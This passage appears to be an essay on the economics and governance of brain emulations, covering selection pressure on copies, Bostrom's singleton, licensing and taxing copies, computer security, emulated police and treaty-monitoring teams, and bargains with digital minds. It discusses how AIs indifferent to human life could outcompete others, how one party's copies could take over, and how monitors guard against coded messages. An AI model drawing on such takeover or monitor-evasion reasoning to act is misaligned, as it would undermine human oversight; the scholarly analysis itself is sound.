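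Someone can value a life that isn't good. Lenders would select emulations for their willingness to accept hard lives, so that willingness is weaker evidence that the lives are good than it would be in someone who wasn't selected for it. A poor person who says she is happy to be alive usually deserves to be believed, and the emulations could be right too. But she has experiences, and if emulations have none, their saying that they value life wouldn't be evidence about their welfare.

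### Minds that rewrite their own rewards

In his 2011 abstract, Koene argues that a thinking being under constant competition most needs a consistent reward mechanism directed at survival. He worries that, without a fixed purpose, a mind that rewrites its rewards might decide that nothing matters and give up on life, or lose to rivals whose rewards are still tied to resources and survival. He infers that most changes to the human mind could endanger it, and that a truly general superintelligent AI may be impossible.

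Being able to change its purposes doesn't leave a mind without any, because it would judge any change to its rewards by the rewards it already has. A mother who loves her children, for example, has a good reason to refuse a pill that would stop her loving them. The more worrying possibilities are that a mind changes its rewards by mistake or is tempted to set its own pleasure permanently to maximum and do nothing else. Minds that did this would probably lose to their competitors, but other minds would take their place. Koene's conclusion about AI therefore doesn't follow, because developers could discard the systems that stopped doing their work and keep the ones that continued.

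Koene hopes uploading will free people from a makeup tuned to the survival of genes. But if he is right about competition, emulations would come under pressure to acquire a makeup tuned to the survival of copies. They could redesign themselves only in ways that didn't put them at a disadvantage.

### Bostrom's singleton

All these outcomes depend on premise 4 of the original argument, that nobody will stop the competition. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain, including taxes and the division of territory. A world democracy, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine could be a singleton. Bostrom also counts a moral code that spread everywhere and was self-enforcing, for instance because its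 followers favoured one another. A government of the Earth would not qualify if there were independent colonies in space.

A singleton could keep competition but change what it rewards, which Bostrom calls reshaping the fitness function. In the example of the two groups, a tax of a tenth of the workaholics' growth would keep the groups level for ever. A single country could impose the tax too, but the workaholics might send themselves to a country that didn't.

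Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. He points to the long trend from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, states and international organisations. Better surveillance and lie detection might continue the trend, while cryptography might hold it back. The trend has not yet produced a world government, and a singleton could form too late to restrain competition. It would probably have the winners' values if it formed after competition had reshaped most minds, and it might be unable to reach colonists who had already left for other stars.

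### Limits on copying, and taxes on it

Governments could try something more modest, such as licensing each copy. This might work at first, because an early emulation would be difficult to hide if it needed around 20,000 AI chips. After a 200-fold improvement in hardware, 100 chips would be enough, and inspectors would have to search far more buildings. A copy of a frontier AI model already needs far fewer than 100 chips, so a limit that worked on emulations could leave AI models, their main competitors, unaffected.

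Countries would also be tempted to cheat. Hanson expects that without a world government or strong treaties, a ban would only delay uploading until some country allowed it, and that even a world government might miss secret copying. Shulman adds that if emulations let an economy double within weeks, a country that allowed them could soon dominate the rest. Others would then have to drop their own rules or accept its influence. Caplan found even a longer doubling time implausible, but a much smaller advantage could still worry a government.

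Sotala raises the same difficulty about AI in *Technology will destroy human nature*, citing a 1960s experiment by the biologist Sol Spiegelman. Spiegelman copied a virus's genetic material over and over in a test tube. Shorter strands copied faster, so the material lost most of its length, including the parts it needed to infect a cell. Sotala suggests that AIs without the burden of respecting human life and property might likewise outcompete those that respect them. The experiment shows what can happen when selection favours only copying speed. Laws and customers can make other traits matter too, provided somebody enforces the laws.

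Instead of a ban, Hanson proposes taxing uploads and their copies to compensate the losers. Total wealth would grow more slowly than without the tax but faster than without uploads. He admits that, measured per copy, the tax would take from the poor and give to the relatively rich. He also warns against making it especially heavy or treating uploads as property, because groups that live apart from the rest of society are more likely to rebel. He gives the example of short people, who don't plot to kill tall people because some of their best friends are tall and such a precedent might make them the next victims.

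A flat tax on copies is a sensible way to share the gains, but it does little about Bostrom's problem because it makes all copying more expensive without favouring minds that are conscious or enjoy themselves. To favour such minds, officials would have to decide which ones deserved a lower rate, but there is no agreed test for consciousness, and enjoyment would be easy to fake if it brought a tax cut.

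### Stolen computers and the case for moving sooner

Licences and taxes both assume that governments and owners control the computers. In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) argue that much of the risk depends on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. Emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can enforce their rights to computing time, but it is more likely to destabilise relations between states if that time is easy to steal. An unlicensed emulation could also use stolen time to run on other people's machines and pay no tax. Poor security would endanger emulations too. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects most of them to fear theft of their minds, and his 1994 essay imagines an upload who loses one copy to pirates and ends up with millions of copies secretly enslaved.

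Eckersley and Sandberg argue that publishing the methods and code for emulation would make it safer if the computers can be kept secure, but possibly more dangerous if they can't. They lean towards openness because they find some reason to think security is achievable.

Eckersley and Sandberg also think that emulation would be broadly safer if it arrived sooner, because processors would be slower and its effects more gradual. Hanson had reached a similar view. He argued that if politics delayed uploading while computers kept improving, the first uploads would run faster and cost less to copy, and copies of a few dozen people might fill nearly every job. Eckersley and Sandberg add, with less confidence, that it may help to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, since there would then be more emulations at the start. This would presumably make it harder for one person's copies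 to take over.

The case for developing emulation quickly was stronger when it looked likely to come before purpose-built AI. If AI comes first, developing emulation early would no longer make the arrival of digital workers gradual. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* roughly estimates that investing before AGI would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 0.003 percentage points per billion dollars. Another worry is that emulation research would speed up AI. Carboncopies' *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* reports that Koene and Sandberg concluded the research may not help AI much, because one can copy a brain without understanding its algorithms. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* disagrees, but accepts that a project could add little danger if someone else had already discovered the important algorithms.

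### Who would do the restraining

Shulman thinks emulations could make a singleton easier to form. A government could use the loyal, short-lived copies of a superorganism as police, with one officer for every other resident. The officers could stop people from building weapons or making illegal copies, and could protect a liberal constitution or maintain a permanent tyranny. Unlike present-day dictators, an emulated one need not grow old and die, and copies of a carefully chosen officer might never refuse to shoot, whereas human soldiers sometimes do.

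Copies could also monitor treaties between governments that distrust each other. Each side would contribute copies to a joint team, and any member could raise the alarm independently. Their messages would be short and public, so that nobody could send secrets in code. The team would regularly return to an earlier saved state, forgetting any military information it had seen. Shulman proposes protecting the team with open-source software that both sides could check, but the governments would also have to trust the hardware, which is harder to inspect.

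Hanson is sceptical that any of this leads to one world power. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, he argues that minds with exactly the same values can still coordinate badly, and that making loyalty easier to secure would at most make organisations somewhat larger. That is a fair objection to the idea that a singleton will form naturally, but it is less reassuring about a government that already controls a country and wants better police.

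Bostrom points out that if a singleton turns out badly, a whole civilisation does. A badly run country today may lose citizens to better-run neighbours or learn from them, but a world state would have no neighbours. Milder controls carry some of the same danger. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) warns that attackers could exploit remote "kill switches" on chips and that companies might capture the regulators. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* adds that a government that limited powerful AI to a trusted minority might reduce terrorism but worsen abuses by that minority. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that neither concentrated nor widespread control is automatically safe, and that a prediction of lasting disaster has to explain why the usual means of correction would fail. One such explanation would be that the police never change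 their minds.

Another approach is to influence which minds enter the competition. Shulman suggests selecting and testing the first emulations for benevolence, so that they could form a singleton before their values moved far from ours. *Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018) recommends informed volunteers of a suitable age, with no brain injury or mental disorder. Those are reasonable medical standards, but they don't screen for benevolence, and lenders would look for compliant people who could repay a loan. Careful selection would have a lasting effect only if the people doing the selecting could also limit which minds their competitors copied.

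People might instead negotiate. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, think present human norms would not always be appropriate for digital minds. Voting is one example, since an upload who could copy herself a million times before an election could win it. Bostrom and Shulman have also recommended exploring a bargain in which digital minds would receive 99.99% of society's resources and humans 0.01%. If the economy grew 10,000-fold, the human share would be worth as much as everything people have today. But humans would need a way to enforce the bargain after giving up nearly all the resources.
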